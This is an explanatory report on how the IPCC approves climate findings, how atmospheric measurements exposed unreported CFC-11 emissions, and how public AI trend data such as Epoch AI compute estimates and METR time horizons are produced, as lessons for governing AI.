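An approval session normally lasts about a week, though in 2021 delegates met online because of the pandemic and took two weeks. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, describes how a chair projects each sentence onto a screen while the report's authors sit on the podium to explain the science. Delegates ask for changes, and the authors say whether each change fits the underlying chapters. If a few countries remain unhappy, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the side of the room. Harder disputes go to a contact group, chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one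 from a developing country. When a sentence comes back to the full meeting and nobody asks to speak, the governments have approved it.

The authors have no formal veto, but De Pryck writes that governments could hardly change a statement without the authors' consent, because the IPCC would face severe criticism. Governments can still agree to delete a sentence. During work on the 2014 Synthesis Report, they nearly cut a paragraph on climate justice, but kept it after its authors threatened to resign.

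After governments approve the summary, they expect authors to change the chapters where necessary to make them consistent with it. When authors did this after the 1995 session, the physicist Frederick Seitz accused them in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting the review process. The rules now allow only the changes needed for consistency, and authors must list them in writing.

### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

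Every IPCC assessment has addressed human influence on the climate, so a reader can follow one finding through the procedure over 26 years.

| Year | Finding | How sure the IPCC was |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | There is a discernible human influence on global climate | "The balance of evidence suggests" it |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | Likely (at least 66%) |
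| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Very likely (at least 90%) |
| 2013 | Human influence was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century | Extremely likely (at least 95%) |
| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | "Unequivocal" |

"Unequivocal" isn't on the likelihood scale. The IPCC used it because it now regarded human influence as an established fact. The 2021 sentence is weaker than the 2013 one in one respect, since it doesn't say how much of the warming people caused. Another sentence in the same summary gives a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C for human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a best estimate of 1.07 °C. The observed warming was 1.06 °C, so people caused essentially all of it.

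Governments fought over these sentences. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi delegates objected repeatedly and exchanged notes with Don Pearlman, an industry lobbyist. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken "very likely", for example by removing "very". They failed, and the finding became stronger in each later report as the records grew longer and the research improved.

By 2022 Saudi Arabia had largely moved on to other wording. Hughes counts seven times it tried to add "unabated" to sentences about emissions during the approval of the third volume. "Unabated" usually means without technology that captures the CO2, so adding it leaves more room for continued fossil fuel use.

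### Why approval binds governments, and what it costs

Approval has no legal force, but it constrains governments because a delegate who disputes a finding in climate negotiations is disputing a text that their own government agreed to. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues write in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that negotiators under the UNFCCC usually don't question the approved view. If scientists alone issued the same text, a government that disliked it could say that it had never been consulted.

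A government can still distance itself from a report it has approved. In 2018 the United States joined in approving a special report on 1.5 °C of warming, but put a statement on record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

Approval is slow. Hughes found that delegates are often still discussing the opening paragraphs at the end of the second day, and most sessions run through at least one night. Governments also add qualifications that make the text longer. The summary of the 2022 volume on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval.

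Bargaining can also remove information that governments might need. In 2014 a graph proposed for the summary of the Fifth Assessment's third volume showed emissions by groups of countries with similar incomes. Many developed countries welcomed it because it showed how quickly emissions were growing in middle-income countries. Some developing countries with fast-growing emissions objected. The UNFCCC divided countries into developed and developing and put the main burden of cuts on the developed group, and governments were negotiating what would replace that division. A contact group met over three days without reaching agreement, so governments left the graph and related text out of the summary. Some of the researchers who had worked on the volume complained that it had become a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people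 read.

Governments removed the graph because it was relevant to a negotiation, though nobody in the dispute had shown it to be wrong. This is worrying because the document is supposed to inform negotiations. The procedure seems to work best for findings such as the cause of warming, where the evidence is strong and no particular country gets the blame.

Large delegations have an advantage in approval sessions. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of five major sessions between 1990 and 2023, 104 sent a single delegate on average, and one person can't sit in the main hall and a contact group at the same time. The European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions in the approvals of the Sixth Assessment's three main volumes. Approval by all governments therefore means that every government could object, though only about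 30 took much part.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

Line-by-line approval covers only the summary, so an error in a chapter can get past it. The Fourth Assessment's 2007 volume on impacts said the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was very high if the Earth kept warming at the same rate. Glaciers of that size could not melt so quickly. The volume cited a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. The date may have come from misreading an older study that gave the year 2350.

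Some reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors didn't deal with their comments properly. When Indian scientists disputed the claim in 2009, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, at first dismissed their work as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that the authors had not followed the IPCC's standards of evidence.

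The mistake was in one paragraph of a very long volume, and it wasn't in the summary or among the findings on the cause of warming. But it did great damage because it became public within weeks of the theft of the East Anglia emails and because the IPCC responded so badly. In March 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for an independent review.

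The review, published that August, found the assessment process successful overall but called for stronger management and more openness. It said review editors should make sure authors respond to serious criticism. It also criticised some authors for stating high confidence in claims that were vague or had little evidence.

The IPCC adopted many of the recommendations. It set up an executive committee and, at a session in Kampala in November 2011, revised its rules on review and approval (IPCC, 2011). A new protocol set out how to investigate and correct possible errors. Under the rules, authors can still use reports from outside scientific journals, but they must check the quality of those reports, and newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources.

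The 2010 review also noted that the IPCC had no policy on conflicts of interest, and governments agreed on one in 2011. Bureau members, authors, review editors and technical staff must disclose professional, financial and other interests that could impair their objectivity or give somebody an unfair advantage. A strong scientific opinion doesn't count as a conflict. A person with a conflict that can't be removed may take part only in exceptional cases, if their contribution is unique and the IPCC can manage and disclose the conflict.

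*Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), a paper on a proposed panel on antimicrobial resistance, lists the conflict-of-interest policy and the error protocol among the IPCC's ways of managing political pressure. The policy doesn't cover government delegates, so the delegate of an oil-producing state can argue over the summary without declaring an interest, as an oil company's employee would have to do before writing a chapter. This is probably unavoidable, since delegates are there to represent their governments' interests.

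### Has the model reached its limits?

Some of the IPCC's sharpest critics now accept its science. In 2022 Bruce Glavovic and two colleagues argued that governments had broken a bargain between science and society by failing to act on the evidence scientists had provided. They wanted researchers to stop producing assessments until governments acted.

For *A Model at its Limits* (2025), Bremer and Wagner interviewed nine IPCC contributors, some of whom shared this frustration. The interviewees valued the rule that reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, because the rule gave the IPCC authority. But some felt that the findings clearly pointed to particular actions and that the rule kept them from saying so.

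Bremer and Wagner also describe how authors tend to be cautious when they summarise many model projections, concentrating on highly certain results and leaving out the extremes. This caution protects the IPCC from accusations of alarmism, but a government planning sea defences may care most about an unlikely disaster.

Others think the bargain is under renegotiation rather than broken. Several interviewees pointed out that the physical science is still improving, even if its main conclusion has hardly changed since 1990. For instance, researchers can now estimate how much climate change contributed to a particular heatwave or drought, which they couldn't do with any confidence before. Interviewees also said that recent extreme events did fall within the range of individual models, although the summary ranges understated them.

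Nine people, most of them senior and European, can't speak for the thousands who have worked on IPCC reports. Still, their complaint about action seems partly misdirected. The IPCC can't make a government close a coal plant, and stopping the reports would remove the only account of the evidence that all governments have approved. Their criticism of the IPCC's caution is stronger, since authors could report unlikely but severe outcomes more prominently without prescribing policy.

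The workload may be a more practical limit. According to the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), the climate literature grew by more than 500% between the Fourth and Sixth Assessments, and the number of review comments by more than 260%, while the author teams grew much less. The assessed literature is also lopsided, as Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* found that 99.95% of the references in the 2021 volume were in English and three-quarters had at least one author based in the United States or the United Kingdom.

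De Pryck describes two proposals for reducing the political pressure. One would give more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, which governments don't edit line by line. The other would move the most contentious political questions to a separate process outside the IPCC. Both would give authors more freedom but lose the government approval that makes the summaries hard to dismiss.

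### The dispute over the Seventh Assessment

The Seventh Assessment began in July 2023, and governments still haven't agreed when to publish it. In November 2028 they are due to hold a Global Stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. If the new reports aren't ready, governments will have to rely on volumes that cover research only up to 2021.

European countries, small island states and many of the poorest countries want all three main volumes before the stocktake. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several others want the second and third in 2029. They say a tight schedule would exclude scientists from countries with fewer resources, who need time to publish research and often can't leave their jobs for unpaid IPCC work. "If you have a process that goes very quickly … it wouldn't be inclusive," Joyce Kimutai, Kenya's representative, told Reuters in *Inside the deadlock at the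 world's top climate science body* (2026).

The imbalance in the literature makes that a serious argument. But several of the governments that want a delay depend heavily on fossil fuels, and ministers from 35 countries have accused unnamed opponents of protecting "entrenched interests", according to ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). The negotiating group of the least developed countries, whose scientists would seem to gain most from extra time, also wants the reports ready for the stocktake. Zambia suggested meeting that deadline while giving developing countries more support and avoiding overlapping review periods.

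Because the IPCC decides by consensus, a minority can delay a decision indefinitely. *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth since 2024 to end without a timetable. The meeting overran, some small delegations had to go home, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended it. In *Holding climate science hostage* (bianet, 2026), a long-time IPCC contributor writes that delegates also left without approving the 2027 budget, and that the fund that pays for the IPCC's work could run out by 2028. The delegates planned to resume online in December. *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* (news.at) reports that the IPCC can carry on working, but that governments have again postponed the decision on the timetable, this time to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027.

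The United States, historically the IPCC's biggest funder, has pulled out. Its delegates stayed away from a meeting in Hangzhou in early 2025, and NASA ended its contract for the staff who supported the third working group. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC, along with the UNFCCC and dozens of other international bodies. American scientists can still be authors, because observer organisations as well as governments can nominate them, and a group of US universities has done so. But if the United States doesn't take part when governments approve the next summaries, other countries won't be able to point out that the US government agreed to them.

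## What did the climate record and the IPCC change in negotiations?

An approved finding matters in a negotiation only if governments act differently because of it. People who want an IPCC for AI often take for granted that the IPCC's findings had this effect. Velasco and colleagues call the IPCC's assessments the foundation of the Paris Agreement but don't trace how the findings got into it. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty on AI and repeat Pouget and colleagues' view that progress on climate first needed a shared understanding of the science.

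The negotiating records show that delegates sometimes waited for a report, cited it or copied numbers from it. In other cases, a report came out shortly before a decision that governments were already going to make.

### Four reports and four decisions

In May 1989 the governing council of the UN Environment Programme recommended that talks on a climate treaty start as soon as possible after the IPCC adopted its first report. The IPCC finished the report in August 1990, and that December the UN General Assembly set up a negotiating committee. Governments tied the start of the talks to the report, though they had decided to negotiate before they knew what it would contain.

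The report had less influence on what governments agreed. It stated with certainty that emissions were raising greenhouse gas concentrations, but it did not expect unmistakable evidence of the effect on temperature for a decade or more. It calculated that holding CO2 at its 1990 level would require an immediate emissions cut of more than 60%. In the UNFCCC, governments made stable concentrations their objective without choosing a level. Developed countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, because the United States refused a binding target. Scholefield and colleagues describe this kind of framework convention as a two-step process, in which governments first accept loosely worded obligations and later specify them in protocols.

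Governments adopted the first protocol in Kyoto in December 1997. They had decided in Berlin in April 1995 to negotiate new targets for developed countries, seven months before they approved the IPCC's sentence on "discernible" human influence. That sentence therefore did not prompt the talks, but the report containing it did affect them once they were under way. In Geneva in July 1996, the American delegate Timothy Wirth cited the report's findings when he announced that the United States would now accept binding targets. Most ministers there endorsed the report as the most authoritative assessment available, over the objections of Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters.

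Negotiators set the targets by bargaining, and nobody could have derived the numbers from an IPCC report. The European Union accepted a cut of 8% from 1990 levels, the United States 7% and Japan 6%, while Australia won the right to increase its emissions by 8%.

Scientists' advice reached the negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement by a documented route. Governments had adopted a limit of 2 °C in 2010 and promised to review it, largely because small island states wanted 1.5 °C. Between 2013 and 2015, more than 70 experts, many of them IPCC authors, answered delegates' questions in a series of meetings. The two people who led the meetings concluded that it was a mistake to regard 2 °C as safe. In Paris, governments agreed to keep warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C. However, the islands had demanded 1.5 °C years before the IPCC's 2013–14 reports, and the IPCC had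 found little research on that limit to assess. Governments had to request a special report on 1.5 °C after they had put it in the treaty.

The United States and China took another step towards Paris on 12 November 2014, when they jointly announced their emissions targets. The IPCC had released the last of those reports ten days earlier, but the two countries' officials had been negotiating in private for months, so the timing is not evidence that the report influenced either government.

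The influence of the October 2018 special report is much easier to trace. The report found that holding warming to 1.5 °C, with little or no overshoot, meant cutting CO2 emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. A week later, the British government cited it when asking its official climate advisers whether to tighten the national target, and in June 2019 Parliament made net zero by 2050 the law. Four governments refused to "welcome" the report in 2018, but at Glasgow in 2021 they and the other governments included the 45% figure and the mid-century date in their joint decision.

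Over these three decades, the IPCC had the most influence on the overall goal and the figures governments used to describe it. There is hardly any sign that it influenced how governments divided the work.

### What the treaties do with data

Governments rarely measure national emissions directly. They calculate them from statistics, using methods that an IPCC task force writes:

emissions = activity × emission factor

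For coal, the activity is the energy in the coal a country burns, and the emission factor is the CO2 released per unit of that energy. The IPCC's standard factor for one common type of coal is 94.6 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, so a country that burns a million terajoules of it reports 94.6 million tonnes. Countries with better data can use their own factors. A national greenhouse gas inventory adds up such calculations for energy, industry, farming, land and waste.

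The total also depends on how inventories convert other gases into their CO2 equivalent. Under Kyoto, a tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of CO2, a value from the IPCC's 1995 report. The Paris rules use 28, from the 2013 report. For a country that emits 10 million tonnes of methane a year, this change raises the methane part of its total from 210 to 280 million tonnes even if its emissions stay the same, so all countries have to use values from the same report.

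For a long time, governments required much more reporting from developed countries than from others. Developed countries had to submit an emissions inventory every year for review by experts from other countries. China published its figures for 1994 in 2004 and its next set, for 2005, in 2012. Under the Paris Agreement, all countries must report every two years, starting in 2024, though developing countries with less capacity have more leeway. Reviewers can point out errors, but they can't punish a government or force it to report. In 2025 the United States missed its deadline, and a campaign group had to obtain the finished inventory through a freedom-of-information request.

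The Paris Agreement also requires a global stocktake every five years. For the first, officials and experts spent about a year assessing emissions inventories, national pledges and the IPCC's latest reports, and governments negotiated the conclusions in Dubai in December 2023. Governments recognised the IPCC's finding that the 1.5 °C limit required cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 43% from 2019 levels by 2030, and for the first time called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. They also estimated that the world would warm by 2.1–2.8 °C even if countries fully carried out their current pledges. Governments assess only their collective progress in a stocktake, so no country has to accept responsibility for the shortfall.

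Whether warming has passed the 1.5 °C limit depends on the baseline and the averaging period. The Paris Agreement specifies neither an averaging period nor dates for "pre-industrial", so the IPCC uses 1850–1900 as the baseline and averages temperatures over 20 years to smooth out natural swings such as El Niño. It dates the crossing of 1.5 °C to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average is above that level. The year 2024, at about 1.55 °C, therefore did not by itself breach the limit. The WMO estimated long-term warming that year at 1.34 to 1.41 °C.

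The drawback of using a 20-year average is delay. If the world warms steadily by 0.25 °C per decade, the average of the past 20 years is about 0.25 °C below the current level, so scientists who rely on measurements alone can confirm that a threshold was crossed only about ten years later. In 2023 Richard Betts and colleagues at the Met Office proposed combining ten years of observations with a ten-year forecast, which would be quicker but would make the figure depend partly on a model's assumptions.

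### How scientists found the missing CFC-11

An emissions inventory is accurate only if the government counts honestly and completely. The best example of outsiders checking such figures against measurements of the atmosphere comes from another treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer.

Manufacturers once used the gas CFC-11 in refrigeration and to make insulating foam. When it breaks down high in the atmosphere, it releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The Protocol required countries to end production by 2010, and they had reported close to none since 2006. Some CFC-11 still leaks from old foam and equipment, which researchers call banks, but they expected those emissions to dwindle.

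Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed. The concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 ppt a year from 2015 to 2017. All three of NOAA's measurement systems showed the slowdown.

A rough calculation shows how emissions can be inferred from a falling concentration. The air contained about 230 ppt of CFC-11, or around 5,200 gigagrams (Gg, or thousand tonnes), at about 22.6 Gg per ppt. With an average lifetime of 57.5 years, about 90 Gg of that breaks down each year. But the concentration fell by only 1.0 ppt a year, or 22.6 Gg, so emissions must have added about 68 Gg a year. Montzka and colleagues' more careful estimate was 67 ± 3 Gg a year for 2014–2016, up from 54 ± 3 Gg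 in 2002–2012.

The slowdown could also have come from changes in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it, so the team looked for other signs of new emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern Hemisphere, where most industry is, and the Southern had grown by 50%. At Mauna Loa, autumn air from eastern Asia had long carried other industrial gases, and after 2012 the level of CFC-11 began to rise and fall with theirs. Detailed atmospheric models suggested that winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but not all of it. Leaks from banks were also unlikely to explain the increase, because the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

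Researchers couldn't locate the source of the rising CFC-11 emissions using measurements from Hawaii. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to record individual plumes of pollution. The researchers explain in Dialogue Earth that they used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, then worked out where emissions must have risen to match the measurements. They found that emissions had risen by about 7 Gg a year in eastern China, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase.

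*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, recalls that the campaign group had also found evidence on the ground, documenting widespread illegal use of CFC-11 in China's foam industry in 2018. Chinese officials then inspected 1,172 chemical firms, found ten small ones that had used CFC-11, and seized 29.9 tonnes of it. Annual emissions had risen by some 7,000 tonnes, so the inspections alone would have made the problem look much smaller.

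Emissions then fell sharply. The later estimates below correct for changes in winds and combine data from NOAA and an independent network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment.

| CFC-11 emissions, Gg a year | 2008–2012 | Peak years | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 | 69 (2014–2018) | 52 |
| Eastern China | 7 | about 15 (2014–2017) | 5 |

Each world total could be off by about 10 Gg, mostly because the lifetime of CFC-11 is uncertain. But a wrong lifetime would shift every year's total in the same direction, so the rise and fall are more certain than the totals.

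Some of the illegal production may have stopped before the 2018 paper was published. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), which the parties to the Protocol had requested, found that eastern China's emissions of two related chemicals had dropped in about 2016 and 2017. Publication and the inspections that followed probably sped up the fall, but the measurements can't separate their effect from changes already under way.

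The damage was small because the episode was short. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that the episode will delay the global recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years. They could not locate all of the excess, because few parts of the world have stations close enough to trace emissions to a region.

Some researchers also think that others have overestimated the illegal production. In *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) modelled how long buildings and refrigerators last and how people dispose of them. They found that the CFC-11 held in these banks could alone have accounted for emissions of 43 Gg a year in 2014–2018, with a range of 26 to 56. The top of that range is close to the 69 Gg that others derived from atmospheric measurements, but the best estimate leaves 26 Gg unexplained. Demolition is also a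 poor explanation for the steep fall in emissions after 2018. The study gives good reason to doubt the exact size of the illegal production, but less reason to doubt that it happened.

CFC-11 is unusually easy to police. It has no natural sources, so an unexpected rise has to come from people. It is much harder to catch a country that understates its fossil fuel use, because plants and oceans exchange many times more CO2 with the air than people emit. CFC-11 also drifts across borders to instruments that the polluter doesn't control, whereas an AI company can keep its test results to itself.

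Detecting emissions doesn't guarantee that countries will stop them, even under the same treaty. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes from some chemical plants. The Daily Climate's *China's chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels* summarises findings that emissions in 2023 were five times what countries had reported, with 40% coming from eastern China. An amendment to the Protocol requires countries to destroy the gas only "to the extent practicable", which makes inaction easy to excuse. *Nations Still Emit Banned Climate Pollutant HFC-23 at High Levels. Now What?* (McKenna and Pike, 2025) adds that the United States might cut its support for the monitoring network. By September 2026 the WMO was warning that scientists were losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the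 global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### An agreement before the evidence was in

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the most successful environmental treaty, before scientists had settled whether CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had proposed in 1974 that they would. In 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Nobody could explain this ozone hole, so negotiators set it aside, and in September 1987 they agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later stressed that they had acted on a theory, without firm measurements of the harm. Research flights over Antarctica produced clear evidence that chlorine from CFCs caused the hole, but their main results appeared after the signing.

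The evidence greatly influenced the Montreal Protocol after it was agreed. The Protocol requires a scientific review at least every four years, and governments can tighten its controls in response. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) calls science one of the foundations of the Protocol's success. Scientists wrote it, so it is hardly neutral on this point, but the history of the amendments supports the claim.

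The treaty has clearly worked, although the size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of its success. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because of unusual weather, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). A NASA researcher estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger at 2000 levels of ozone-depleting chemicals.

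### Do experts or costs decide?

Climate negotiators have achieved much less than the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, despite having much stronger science. CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2024, while the IPCC went from calling human influence on the climate "discernible" to calling it "unequivocal". Emissions might have grown faster without the treaties. In Dubai, governments noted that some projections before the Paris Agreement had put warming at around 4 °C, well above the range they now expected if they kept their pledges. But part of that improvement comes from cheap solar panels and other technology, and nobody can say exactly how much.

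The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known argument for the influence of experts. In 1992 he described "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share an understanding of a problem and of how to deal with it. Officials who face an unfamiliar problem may not know what is in their country's interest, so they turn to these specialists, who can change what governments want as well as what they know. One of his examples was the ozone treaty, where atmospheric scientists and their allies in US agencies and the UN had persuaded governments that CFCs were a serious danger before the damage was certain. But in 2004 he argued that governments controlled the IPCC too closely for its scientists to have the same influence.

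Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued the same year that more research can make a political conflict worse. A complicated subject gives each side respectable findings that fit its values. One side can stress the risk of a catastrophe and the other the cost of preventing it, and both can ask for more studies while they put off a decision. He thought people have to argue openly about values first, and can then ask scientists to help with a goal they share.

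The economist Scott Barrett looked at what governments stood to gain. American officials estimated that the cuts agreed in Montreal would cost the United States about $21 billion and, even if it acted alone, bring it around $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes were being developed. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. The Kyoto Protocol had no serious penalty for leaving, and there was no cheap substitute for coal and oil. Canada accepted the science but missed its target by a wide margin and announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

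Barrett seems to have the better explanation of why the ozone and climate treaties turned out so differently, since scientists agreed, if anything, more strongly on climate. But his account assumes that governments know what they stand to gain. The American estimate of $1.4 trillion came from research on ozone and skin cancer, and without that research the Montreal agreement would not have looked like a good deal. Sarewitz's warning applies better to the fights over money and blame than to the dispute over whether people were causing the warming, which the evidence eventually settled among governments.

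An experiment that Barrett published with Astrid Dannenberg in 2012 suggests when better evidence can help. Groups of volunteers could prevent a large loss for everyone by contributing enough money to a common pot. Most groups raised enough when they knew exactly how much was needed, but nearly all fell short when they knew only a range, because each player could hope that a smaller sum would do. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Climate scientists haven't been able to give negotiators such a precise threshold. The damage grows with each fraction of a degree, and governments chose 1.5 °C and 2 °C as limits partly because they needed a number to negotiate over.

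## What public data on AI trends exist, and how accurate are they?

Climate negotiators had no precise threshold to work with, but they could find out how warm the planet was. Governments that want to follow AI trends have to rely on a few recent data series from non-profit groups, a university, a British government institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Some measure the computing power behind models, others measure how well models do on tests, and a few count businesses that use AI or accidents that involve it.

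An outsider can check a published figure by redoing the calculation from the original data, as Muir Russell's team did with the station records, or by measuring again with separate equipment, as NOAA did alongside Scripps on Mauna Loa. For the best AI series, outsiders can usually redo the calculation but can rarely make a separate measurement.

### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute, keeps a database of more than 3,500 machine-learning models, the oldest from 1950. For each model, staff record what they can find about its training compute, number of parameters and size of training data, with notes on how they reached each estimate. Anyone can download the database and reuse it with credit to the source. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the database changes daily, so a researcher who cites a number from it should also note the date.

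Some developers publish their training compute. For many others, Epoch's staff use the rule of thumb that gave about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the factor of six. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. It then makes a second pass through the model to work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these Epoch counts only the parameters used.

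The other main method starts from the hardware. OpenAI reported in 2020 that training iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. The chip can do up to 125 trillion operations a second, but chips in large training runs usually reach only 30–50% of their top speed. At 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Both methods can be used for Llama 3.1. Meta disclosed about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and said that training ran at 38–43% of that speed. These figures give 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10–25% more than the first method. The two estimates agree closely, but all the inputs come from Meta, so the agreement can't show that Meta reported them correctly.

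Estimates for closed models are much less accurate. If a developer publishes neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens, an outsider might guess that a model has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.33 trillion | 1 trillion | 3 trillion |
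| Training tokens | 6.7 trillion | 20 trillion | 60 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

The estimate can be nine times too high or too low, because the errors multiply. California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the outsider couldn't tell from this estimate whether the law covers this model.

The two guesses are unlikely to both be off by a factor of three in the same direction. If each guess has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value, and the errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the compute estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 4.7. But the errors may well be related, since developers tend to train bigger models on more data.

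Epoch grades its records by this kind of uncertainty. It expects 90% of "confident" values to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of about 31. GPT-4 is graded "speculative" because its estimate depends on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time.

When even such reports are missing, Epoch sometimes infers a model's compute from its test scores. It warns researchers to leave these entries out when they study how compute affects scores, because their results would otherwise partly reflect the relationship Epoch assumed.

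Figures on notable models, such as the UN AI panel's 91% private-sector share, need similar care because they depend on what counts as notable. Epoch includes a model if it set a record on a recognised test, if other researchers cited it more than 1,000 times, or if it was widely used or historically important. One version of the list also includes models that cost over a million dollars to develop, which is bound to favour companies over universities.

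### One index from many tests

Training compute is an input, and a developer can use it well or badly. To track what models can do, Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. It fits a curve of this form to all the scores at once:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(M − B)))

M is the model's capability, B is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

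This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model X scores 60% and model Y scores 80% on an easy benchmark, while Y scores 30% and model Z scores 60% on a hard one. Because Y was tested on both, the fit can place Z above Y and Y above X. Researchers who build temperature series face a similar problem when one station closes and another opens, and they also need the two records to overlap.

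Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, though, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a point has no physical meaning, unlike a degree of temperature. Because the fit uses all the results together, adding a benchmark can also slightly change older models' scores.

Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report from ixbt.com. The two figures cover different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. But a small difference in points can mean a large one in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time doubles with every five points. By that rule,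 a year's gain of 14 points multiplies the length by 7, and a year's gain of 16.4 points multiplies it by almost 10.

### From timed humans to a time horizon

Those task lengths come from METR, whose unit, the time horizon, is easier to understand. Its researchers introduced the measure in March 2025, and a later version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reports that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR publishes the current results on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

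METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8). These people are new to the task, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

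Next, each model attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. The test suite it began using in January 2026 has 228 tasks, some of which take a person a second and others more than 20 hours.

METR then fits a curve to the results. The formula that METR (2026) gives is equivalent to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed passes and failures most probable. A task counts for less if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so that 20 versions of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

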